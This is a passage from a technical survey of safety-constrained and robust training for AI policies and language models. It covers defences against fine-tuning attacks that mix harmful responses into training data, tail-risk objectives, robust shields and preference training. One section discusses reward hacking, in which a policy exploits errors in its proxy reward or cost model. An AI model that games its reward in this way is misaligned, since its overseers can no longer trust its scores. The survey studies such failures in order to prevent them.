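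The constant κ determines how quickly a violation must shrink. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to the inverse of the learning rate, so each step should bring G to zero or below if the straight-line approximation is accurate. Their method recalculates λ at every step, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier adjusts to violations over many updates. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds in one test.

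The theory assumes exact values of G and its gradient, but the experiments estimated them from batches of ten safety examples. At α = 5%, a single violation puts a batch over the limit. The optimizer also rescales the step separately for each weight, so the model does not move exactly in the direction d. Training therefore does not guarantee that the final model meets the constraint, and the developer has to measure whether it does.

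Niu and colleagues use a similar idea in reverse, to stop safety training from damaging general abilities. They remove the part of each safety update that would change the layers' outputs on a sample of general text.

### What the constraint enforces

The main experiments used τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 5%. At these settings, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ, so the constraint simplifies to

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

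By Markov's inequality, at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%, of the examples can then have an increase above 0.1. The chance constraint is now a limit on a mean in which examples that improve count as zero, so they cannot offset those that get worse. This rules out the earlier case in which 60% of examples got worse and the average did not change.

The limit is much stricter than the original chance constraint. If the loss rises by 0.006 on every example, the model violates the limit, even though each safe response is only 0.6% less likely than before and none comes near the threshold. The correction also gives the worst examples no extra weight. At these settings the ramp has a slope of 10 wherever the loss has risen at all, so an example whose loss rose by 0.001 has the same weight in the gradient as one whose loss rose by 1.

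A steeper ramp would approximate a count of violations more closely for small changes. At β = 100, increases of up to 0.09 would count as zero violations. But an increase of 1 would count as 91 violations instead of 10, so a few bad examples could dominate training.

The settings also determine whether the starting model satisfies the constraint. Before fine-tuning, Δ is zero for every example, and the left side is 1 − βτ, or zero if that is negative. The starting model therefore passes only if

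1 − βτ ≤ α

At τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the left side is zero. At β = 1 it is 0.9, and the average loss on the safety examples must fall by at least 0.85 to meet a limit of 5%. This would require further safety training, although the purpose was to preserve the safety the model already had.

### Harm and accuracy under attack

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 safe responses from the BeaverTails dataset, calling the result the aligned model. They then trained each aligned model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, of which half came from an ordinary task and half were harmful responses to harmful prompts. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

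A classifier checks the model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts, and the harm score is the share of responses to which it assigns more than a 40% probability of belonging to at least one category of harm. The table compares the aligned model with models produced by ordinary and constrained fine-tuning, with results averaged over three runs. Harm scores for AG News were close to those for SST-2.

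| Model and task | Harm: aligned | Harm: ordinary | Harm: constrained | Accuracy: aligned | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
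| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 83.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

Constrained training kept harm close to the aligned model's level in every case and remained effective as the attack grew stronger. When the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50% on SST-2, the harm score of Qwen 4B rose from 31.1% to 34.0% under constrained training and from 42.5% to 54.6% under ordinary training.

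The Qwen models could already do SST-2, so GSM8K is a better test of how much the constraint reduces accuracy. With the constraint, Qwen 4B gained only about a fifth as much accuracy as it did with ordinary training, and it ended slightly below the 28% it had scored before the alignment stage. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is with other defences that keep harm at the aligned model's level. Two of these, SafeLoRA and AsFT, reached only 13.5% and 13.8% accuracy.

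By that standard the constrained method did best, but its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In a separate comparison with a Lagrange multiplier, it scored 14.0% on GSM8K, below the aligned model's 17.0%, so in at least some runs the model learned almost nothing about the task. The multiplier scored 15.5% but with more harm (38.0% against 30.3%). The two methods differed little on the other two tasks.

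A developer might also accept slightly more harm for much better performance. SafeGrad is a defence that resolves conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient. With 5% of the data harmful, its harm score was 41.5%, compared with 38.6% for the constrained method, and its GSM8K accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 39.5%.

Llama's harm score stayed near 78% because the constraint limits deterioration from the aligned model, which already scored 78.6%. The alignment stage had made Llama worse by this measure, raising its score from 55.3%, and had also raised Qwen 9B's score from 43.4% to 54.6%. Choosing a safer reference model might reduce harm more than tightening α.

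### Does the tolerated rate control harm?

A tolerated rate of 5% means that at most 5% of known safe responses may become noticeably less likely. It does not limit harmful responses to 5%, because the harm score measures what the model writes. Harm might still rise when α is looser. Entesari and Fazlyab varied the settings on SST-2 with Qwen 4B, again with half the data harmful.

| τ | α | β | Left side at the start | Starts within the limit? | Harm | Accuracy |
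|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 31.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 32.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 35.0% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | No | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 10 | 0.9 | No | 31.1% | 92.5% |
| 0 | 5% | 10 | 1 | No | 32.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1 | 0.9 | No | 30.3% | 92.5% |

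Raising α from 1% to 20% left the harm rate between 30% and 32%, with no consistent direction. Entesari and Fazlyab interpret this as robustness, which is convenient for a developer who doesn't want to tune the method. But it also means that α did not determine the harm rate, so a developer cannot keep harm to a tolerable rate by setting α to that rate.

Changing α may have made so little difference because every value tested sets a very strict constraint. At τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the limit on the average loss increase is α/10, which runs from 0.001 to 0.02 across these tests. Even the loosest setting allows safe responses to become only about 2% less likely on average. A test with a much larger τ, or a steeper ramp, would show more clearly whether the developer can trade safety for accuracy.

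Entesari and Fazlyab used another method, Antibody, for the alignment stage and then applied the same constraint. Starting from this safer reference model gave stronger evidence that the loss is an imperfect measure of harm.

| Model | Harm: Antibody reference | After SST-2 | After AG News | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 20.4% | 37.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 9B | 22.4% | 44.4% | 36.4% | 34.1% |
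| Llama 8B | 42.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 54.3% |

Harm rose by 12 to 22 percentage points, although the constraint was supposed to preserve the reference model's safety. On SST-2, Qwen 4B ended with more harm than when it started from the less safe reference (37.8% against 34.0%). Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on the safety examples misses part of what Antibody added, and that τ, which they did not retune, may need to be tighter for this reference. For future work, they propose constraining a reward model's scores of the fine-tuned model's own responses, which would be closer to the harm a developer cares about.

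### Training on the worst responses

Other methods put the tail of lowest-scoring responses into the objective. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the gradual schedule of Greenberg and colleagues to RLHF. The policy first learns from whole batches of scored responses, and the algorithm then drops more and more of the high-scoring ones until only the worst share α remains. The starting model has already learned from positive examples, so it produces some good responses to reinforce.

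They tested this on small models that had to continue film reviews positively or complete toxic text without adding to the toxicity. On the film prompts with the most negative sentiment, GPT-2 scored an average of −2.61 for sentiment. Ordinary RLHF raised this to −1.16, and the risk-averse version raised it to −0.44. The gap was smaller on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, where ordinary RLHF scored −1.51 and the risk-averse version −1.11 in a single run. The text also became slightly less fluent, by a standard measure. In the tests of different settings, α ranged from 20% to 40%, so the method focused more on difficult cases than on rare disasters.

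A policy trained this way has a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make α an input, so one model can be more or less cautious without retraining. During training, they draw α at random, generate several responses to each prompt, and maximize the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses. A small network predicts, for each prompt and α, the reward cut-off for this worst fraction. To adapt the policy to α, another network mixes five sets of additional attention weights. These additions enlarge a 70-million-weight model by about 1%.

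Training used α values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and testing used values in between. The table shows results for the safety task, where each score is the average over the worst share α of responses. Responses were scored by a cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project with its sign reversed, so higher scores are safer.

| Policy | α = 20% | α = 40% | α = 60% | α = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
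| Trained only at 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate policy for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable policy nearly matched the separate ones, but so did the policy trained only at 10%. Extra caution barely hurt performance on this task, perhaps because the evaluation measured safety but not helpfulness. An adjustable α was more useful for film reviews. At α = 80%, the adjustable policy averaged 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the policy trained at 10%, though the results varied considerably between runs.

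Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, which can also hide concentrated harm. In the earlier example, two models each give harmful responses 1% of the time, but the first has the same risk on every prompt and the second has all of its harm on 1% of prompts. With a cost of 1 for harm and α = 10%, the first model has a CVaR of 0.1 on every prompt. The second has a CVaR of 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01 and it appears ten times safer under this objective.

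### A tail objective is not a limit

Minimizing CVaR does not ensure that the worst responses are acceptable, and it can sacrifice helpfulness when they already are. Suppose a developer requires a CVaR of at most 2. If training can choose only between policies with CVaRs of 8 and 5, minimizing CVaR selects the policy with 5, which still fails the requirement. If the choice is between a very helpful policy with a CVaR of 1.5 and one with a CVaR of 0.5 that refuses half of all requests, minimizing CVaR selects the one that refuses. Under a constraint, both of these policies would be acceptable, and training would select the more helpful one.

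Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. maximize the tail of a single reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Neither method sets a maximum level of harm. The value of α determines which responses receive attention, and Liu et al. acknowledge that there seems to be no generally accepted way to choose it. They recommend that developers restrict users in high-stakes fields to a tested range of α, since a user could raise it to make the model less cautious.

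Chittepu and colleagues maximize helpfulness while constraining the tail of the cost distribution. They require that the share of responses above any cost threshold be no larger than under a reference policy. In effect, this is a chance constraint at every threshold, and a policy that meets it also has a mean cost and CVaR no worse than the reference policy's. In training, they approximate the requirement with a measure of how far one cost distribution must move to match the other, and they can weight the tail more heavily. The limit again depends on the reference policy, so if 40% of that policy's responses exceed the cost that a developer considers harmful, the new policy may exceed it just as often.

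## Training against a set of possible distributions

The training methods so far learn from one simulator or one dataset, so the safety limits they enforce may not hold if conditions in use are different. When training with an ambiguity set, the algorithm adds a step to each update in which it looks for the distribution in the set that is worst for the current policy, then improves the policy under that distribution. A developer can define the set over the environment's dynamics, the preference data or the score, and the policy is protected only against the variations the set includes.

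### Worst-case dynamics

A robot trained in a simulator may later meet a slipperier floor or a stronger wind. A robust constrained Markov decision process allows for this by replacing the single transition model of a CMDP with an ambiguity set of models. If P stands for a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, the problem is

maximize (the lowest J(θ) over all P in the set) subject to (the highest E[C] over all P in the set) ≤ τ

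Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The worst-case cost of a state is then its immediate cost plus the worst average cost of the next state, so an algorithm can work backwards through the episode as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with no constraint (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025, *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*).

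Rectangularity makes the trained policy more cautious, because the worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a drone flies out along a cliff and back, and the wind blows steadily from the east or the west all day. An east wind gives a 10% chance of a crash on the way out and none on the way back, and a west wind does the reverse, so the true risk is 10% on any day. A rectangular set also includes days when the wind reverses at the halfway point, which raises the worst-case risk to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A 15% limit would therefore rule out the flight, even though the true risk is within the limit in either wind.

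The effect of a small radius also accumulates over an episode. A total variation set of radius r = 0.001 can include transition models that send a robot into a hazard with probability 0.001 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. Even a radius this small can therefore leave no useful policy that satisfies the safety constraint.

### Why the Lagrange multiplier can fail

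Under mild conditions, an ordinary CMDP has strong duality, meaning that for some multiplier, the maximum of reward minus the multiplier times (cost minus limit) equals the best reward achievable within the limit. This property justifies using a Lagrange multiplier. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove with a two-state example that strong duality can fail when reward and cost have different worst cases.

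The example is easier to picture as a machine that earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs and nothing for a step of maintenance. At each running step, the policy tries to start maintenance with probability x. The attempt succeeds with probability between 25% and 75%, and the machine runs again after one step of maintenance. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted amount of maintenance must be at least 0.1. The worst case for reward is a success rate of 75%, because the machine then stops most often, and the worst case for the maintenance requirement is 25%.

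| Probability x of trying | Worst-case maintenance | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.42 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 1.455 |

The best policy has x = 0.42. If training instead maximizes reward plus a multiplier times maintenance, the best x is 0 for every multiplier below about 2.45 and 1 for every multiplier above it. No multiplier gives the right policy, as in the cosine problem at the start. The Lagrangian calculation also gives an optimal reward of 1.755, which no x can achieve while meeting the requirement.

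A weighted coin flip at the start of each run would achieve it. If the machine never tries maintenance in 55% of runs and always tries it in the other 45%, the averages are 0.1 and 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention a proof by other researchers that strong duality holds for a different class of policies, so whether it fails depends partly on which policies the developer allows. But a developer may not want a rule that leaves more than half of the runs without maintenance.

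### Rectified robust policy optimization

Ma and colleagues avoid the multiplier by keeping a target for the reward and treating it as one more constraint. In terms of costs, each round goes as follows.

1. Estimate the worst-case reward and worst-case costs of the current policy. For several common ambiguity sets, this requires only a correction to the ordinary estimate.
2. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, change the policy to reduce that cost and ignore the reward.
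3. If all costs pass but the reward is below the target by more than the tolerance, change the policy to raise the reward.
4. If the costs and the reward all pass, save the policy and make its reward the new target.

The algorithm returns the best policy it has saved. As written, step 4 would stall because the unchanged policy meets its own target in the next round. Setting the target above the achieved reward by more than the tolerance would fix this.

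After n rounds, the expected gap between the policy's worst-case reward and the best possible one is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√n and the other to the diameter of the ambiguity set. The tolerance for violations includes a similar diameter term. More training shrinks only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest for large sets, where a developer would most want it. An earlier version of the paper omitted the diameter term, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a public discussion of the proof.

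They compared the method with CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it builds on. On a 4-by-6 grid, the robot's moves always succeeded during training, but it sometimes slipped in the test. CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to hazards, and the robust method learned a longer, safer one. A stricter cost limit would not have helped CRPO here, because a robot that follows the short path exactly, without slipping, never touches a hazard. Its cost in training is therefore zero, which meets any limit.

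In this test, Ma and colleagues used a set that can give some probability to outcomes the simulator never produces. A KL set around a simulator with no randomness contains only that simulator, whatever its radius, so it would have added no protection. Wasserstein sets around the dynamics can also cover new outcomes if these are close to the old ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) includes these sets in its survey.

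In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both methods learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but the robust method had a much lower cost when gravity rose by 20%. On a simulated running task with an energy limit, a robust method without the constraint earned the most reward but broke the limit. The new method stayed within the limit and earned more than a robust Lagrangian method. The developer chooses the radius in all of these tests. The tests show that a suitable set can help with a known kind of change, but they don't show how to choose a set for a change nobody anticipated.

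### Keeping the multiplier and training an adversary

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the multiplier and trains the transition model against the policy. It updates the policy in small steps to improve a combined score of reward and multiplier-weighted cost, and updates the transition model in small steps within the ambiguity set to worsen that score. With exact values, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n updates. When the values are estimated from samples, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many samples.

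Each update uses a single transition model for both reward and cost. The theory assumes that under every model in the set some policy meets the limits with room to spare, and it derives strong duality from this assumption. That step is valid for any one fixed model but not for the robust problem. In the maintenance machine example, always trying gives at least 0.222 when only 0.1 is required, so the assumption holds, but the robust problem still has a duality gap.

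In tests on dynamics in the set, the method had a better penalized return than robust versions of PPO-Lagrangian and one other algorithm. A penalized return combines reward and violations in one number, so a policy with a high value may still have exceeded its limits.

### Policies that remember what they have spent

A robust policy may also need to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. In an example from Ganguly and Ghosh, an agent passes through one of two rooms with equal probability. One room gives a unit of reward and the other a unit of safety credit. In the last room, the agent chooses between one more unit of reward and one more unit of credit. Its expected total credit must be at least one unit in the worst case.

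An agent that remembers its route takes whichever unit it lacks, so it always ends with one of each. An agent that sees only its current room must choose credit with a fixed probability q. If a probability of 0.1 can shift between the first two rooms, the worst case for credit is a 40% chance of passing through the credit room, so q must be at least 60%. The worst case for reward is a 40% chance of passing through the reward room, and the agent chooses reward only 40% of the time at the end. Its worst-case reward is therefore 0.8, instead of the 1 it would get if it remembered its route or if there were no ambiguity.

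Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and work backwards from the last step. For each combination of state and budget, they solve a small linear program to find the action probabilities that maximize worst-case reward while meeting the budget. The same construction can enforce a chance constraint by checking, at the end, only whether the total met its limit.

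If no action can stay within the remaining budget, the algorithm maximizes reward alone. Ganguly and Ghosh argue that such states are very unlikely, but a developer who cares about the size of a violation would want the policy to limit further damage instead.

They also give the first bound on how many simulator queries such a problem needs without assuming access to a separate optimizer. For total variation sets, the bound grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions, the fifth power of the episode length, and 1/e², where e is the permitted error in both reward and constraint. For KL sets, the bound also contains the inverse square of the smallest transition probability, which makes it very large when dangerous events are rare.

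This method also takes the radius as an input. On two small benchmarks, it reached its final reward in fewer iterations than two other robust algorithms. On one benchmark, the final rewards were the same. The tests measured worst-case values over the assumed set, so they don't provide evidence about changes outside it.

### Robust shields

Data can also determine the size of the set. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) construct a shield, a filter that restricts the policy's choice of actions during and after training. Their chance constraint requires the probability of ever breaking a safety rule to be at most α under every transition model in the set.

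The method samples each action in each state many times and computes a confidence interval for every transition probability. Together, the intervals contain the true model with 95% probability. If the environment has 1,000 possible transitions, each interval may have a 0.005% chance of missing the true probability. A transition that never occurs in 100 tries could then have a true probability of up to 10%. After 10,000 tries, the upper limit is 0.1%. Unlike a KL set, these intervals allow events that never appear in the data to have a positive probability.

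The shield then divides α, as a risk budget, among possible futures. Suppose α is 5%, and an action leads to an icy patch with a probability of at most 20%. Even the most careful policy has a 10% chance of an accident on the ice, so the action uses up to 2 percentage points of the budget. The shield allows the action and can leave a budget of 3.75% for the case without ice, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 5%. It blocks any choice whose worst-case average budget exceeds what remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit under every distribution in the set. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best permitted policy earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

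The experiments covered three kinds of environment, including versions of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. The main comparison was with shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, which often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met that level. Their rewards were lower with few samples, but with plentiful data they came close to the reward of a fully known environment. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. The measured violation rates are less persuasive than the proof because each evaluation used 15 episodes, and 15 safe episodes are compatible with a violation rate of 18%.

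The intervals account for sampling error but not for later changes in the environment. If the floor becomes slipperier after the developer collects the samples, the true model may lie outside the set. The method also requires a finite description of every state that matters for safety, which is feasible for a grid but not for a conversation.

### Robust preference training

For language models, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts the ambiguity set around the preference data. People in another country or another year may prefer different responses than the people who labelled the training set did.

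Their starting point is DPO, which infers rewards from the policy's own probabilities. Let π be the policy, π₀ the starting model, and b the weight on staying close to it. For a prompt with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the inferred difference in reward is

m = b · [ ln( π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − ln( π(y₂) / π₀(y₂) ) ]

Under the standard model of comparisons, people choose y₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability, ln(1 + e^(−m)). Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over the data, and the robust version minimizes the highest average loss under any distribution in a set around the data.

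With a KL set, nature can only reweight the pairs. To find the worst weights, attach a multiplier T to the limit on divergence and maximize the average loss minus T times the divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

weight of pair i proportional to exp(ℓᵢ / T)

With T = 1, three pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.1 get weights of 10%, 18% and 72%. The exact method would adjust T until the divergence equals r. KL-DPO instead fixes T by hand to make training practical and computes the weights from the current losses, so the radius corresponding to T changes during training.

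Xu and colleagues used values of T between 0.005 and 0.1 in their main tests. At T = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets almost 500 million times as much weight, so practically all the weight goes to the worst pair. In a batch of 64, this corresponds to a KL radius of about 4.2, far larger than the 0.01 in the earlier examples.

Wasserstein DPO lets nature move the pairs instead. Its distance uses squared movements, so a radius r limits the root-mean-square movement to r. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pair i, a small movement vᵢ raises the loss by about gᵢ · vᵢ. The largest possible rise in the average is r times the root-mean-square length of the gradients, so the robust loss is approximately

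(average loss) + r · √(average of |gᵢ|²)

Ordinary gradient methods can minimize this approximation, given a numerical representation of the text. The result that justifies it applies when r shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. An r of that size is on the scale of sampling error and is too small to represent a large change in people's preferences.

The theoretical guarantees for robust training also require more data. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robustly trained weights shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4), compared with N^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for robust training, but only four times as much for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

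In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the evaluation resembled the training data and got worse as the two diverged, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a larger experiment, they used a reward model to choose the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, trained Llama models on these choices, and tested the models on general benchmarks.

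| Model | Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B | Wasserstein DPO, r = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B | KL-DPO, T = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B | Wasserstein DPO, r = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B | KL-DPO, T = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
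| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B | KL-DPO, T = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KL-DPO improved most scores, but the 8B model's multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. After ordinary DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 3B model, which suggests that the training may have damaged the 8B model. The comparison does not include the models before training, so part of KL-DPO's advantage could be that it did less damage.

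None of these benchmarks measures harm, and the method does not limit it. The robust loss protects average agreement with people's preferences, so a disagreement about the style of a poem counts as much as one about a dangerous request if their losses are equal. Even a low loss on a dangerous prompt is weak evidence of safety. Suppose training raises the probability of a particular refusal from 10% to 40% and lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer from 1% to 0.1%. With b = 1, the loss on this pair is only about 0.02, but nearly 60% of responses could still be harmful answers with different wording. Limiting harm under changed preferences would require a separate measure of harm and a limit on its highest average across the distributions in the set.

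### Corrupted feedback

Giving more weight to pairs with high losses is risky when some labels are wrong. Suppose a policy has learned people's preferences well, with m = 3 on every correctly labelled pair, but 1% of the labels are flipped. The loss on each flipped pair is 3 higher than on the others, so KL-DPO with T = 1 gives it 20 times the weight. Together, the flipped pairs receive 17% of the total weight.

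*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) reduces the influence of comparisons that could do the most damage. A person compares each episode with a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may flip up to F labels in total. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the goal is a high average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes.

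Before it sees a label, the algorithm calculates how uncertain the reward estimate is for that episode's features. If the uncertainty is above a cap, the algorithm weights the comparison by the cap divided by the uncertainty. This limits how far each flipped label can shift the estimate. The algorithm adds that limit times F, the number of flipped labels, to the radius of its set of plausible reward functions. The data and F therefore determine the radius, but the developer has to supply a valid upper limit on F, which is hard to know in practice.

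Wrong labels do more harm when training focuses on bad episodes. In the bound on total lost performance, the term for flipped labels is proportional to F/α, because CVaR can give a bad episode up to 1/α times its normal weight. At α = 5%, this term is 20 times as large as for the ordinary mean.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and α = 20%. Its total loss was about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all comparisons equally. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had a lower loss than either, but its set of plausible rewards was unreliable. In every trial with 80 flips, that set excluded the true reward function at some point during training.

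Unlike the other methods in this section, this one encourages exploration by acting on the most favourable reward function in its set, rather than the least favourable. This helps it learn a good policy eventually, but the method sets no limit on harm and could lead to risky choices while it learns.

### Rewards that only resemble the true one

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the least favourable reward in an ambiguity set. They address reward hacking, in which a policy scores high on a proxy reward but does worse on the true one. They assume that the two rewards have a known correlation ρ on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The ambiguity set contains every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy.

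The worst case has an exact formula. Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times an unknown part Z, which is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let m now be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let L be the factor by which it makes each case more or less common than the reference policy does. The variance of L is the χ² divergence between the two policies' behaviour. The covariance of L with the proxy is m, so the part of L that the proxy does not explain has a variance of χ² − m². The worst Z is low exactly where that part is high, which gives

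(worst true reward) = ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

The reference policy scores 0. With ρ = 0.8, a modest change with m = 1 and χ² = 1.5 guarantees a gain of 0.38. A larger change with m = 1.5 and χ² = 5 scores higher on the proxy but guarantees a gain of only 0.20. If ρ is 0.4, even the modest change could leave the policy 0.25 below the reference.

In five environments, this method had a higher worst-case reward than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes the whole χ² divergence, including the part due to following the proxy. That is unsurprising, since the method maximizes worst-case reward. More usefully, Liu and colleagues also found higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. In a variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the developer can inspect the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is vulnerable to.

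The developer picks the correlation ρ, which plays the role of the radius. A lower ρ allows more disagreement and makes the policy more cautious. The true reward is hidden, so ρ can't be measured directly, but people could estimate it by judging a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

### When the policy finds errors in its cost model

An ambiguity set around the prompts or the dynamics does not protect against a policy that exploits an error in its cost model, because the same wrong score applies throughout the set. A set of scoring functions can allow for such errors. In the approach of Liu and colleagues, the true score stays in the set however the policy changes, because the correlation depends only on the reference policy's behaviour. But the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Suppose the cost model scores a dangerous response as harmless, and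 this response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses but half of the new policy's. The error may hardly affect the correlation, but the χ² divergence is about 2,500. Even with ρ = 0.9, the penalty is about 22 standard deviations if the proxy reward has not improved, so an exact calculation would reject the new policy.

However, developers have to estimate the divergence during training, and a sample of 1,000 reference responses will probably not include the misjudged one. Liu and colleagues stress that the method's robustness depends on accurate estimates of how often each policy reaches each case. If the reference policy never produces some behaviour, the correlation places no restriction on that behaviour's true reward, and the guarantee does not apply to a policy that adopts it.

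Language models have an advantage here, because a developer can calculate the probability of any given response under both policies. But the method could become very cautious. If a new policy makes each of the 200 tokens in a response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The method could then penalize ordinary improvements in style as heavily as exploiting an error.

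A developer can keep the divergence small by training in stages, at each stage collecting new human judgments of the current policy's responses and making that policy the next reference. The developer then has to estimate the correlation again, and it will be lower if the policy has learned to produce responses that the cost model misjudges.

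## Testing whether the trained model meets its constraint

Training selects a policy based on its results on the training data, so the policy's violation rate there is usually lower than its true rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.1% and training chooses among 100 policies that each violate the constraint on 0.2% of prompts. Each policy has a 14% chance of showing no violations on 1,000 training prompts. If their results are independent, at least one policy will almost certainly show none, and training will choose such a policy. Training also tends to use up any slack in a constraint, as it did in the fairness experiment by Xue and colleagues.

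The developer therefore has to test the finished policy on cases that played no part in training it or choosing its settings. The prompts themselves must be new, not just the responses, because the policy may have learned to handle only the old prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so 100 responses to each of 30 new prompts do not amount to 3,000 independent cases.

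### Counting violations on fresh cases

If a policy violates the constraint with probability p, then n independent tests show no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the developer can rule out every p for which this probability is below δ. The remaining values satisfy

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

At δ = 5%, the right side is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives roughly three billion program runs. Looser requirements take fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show with 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time.

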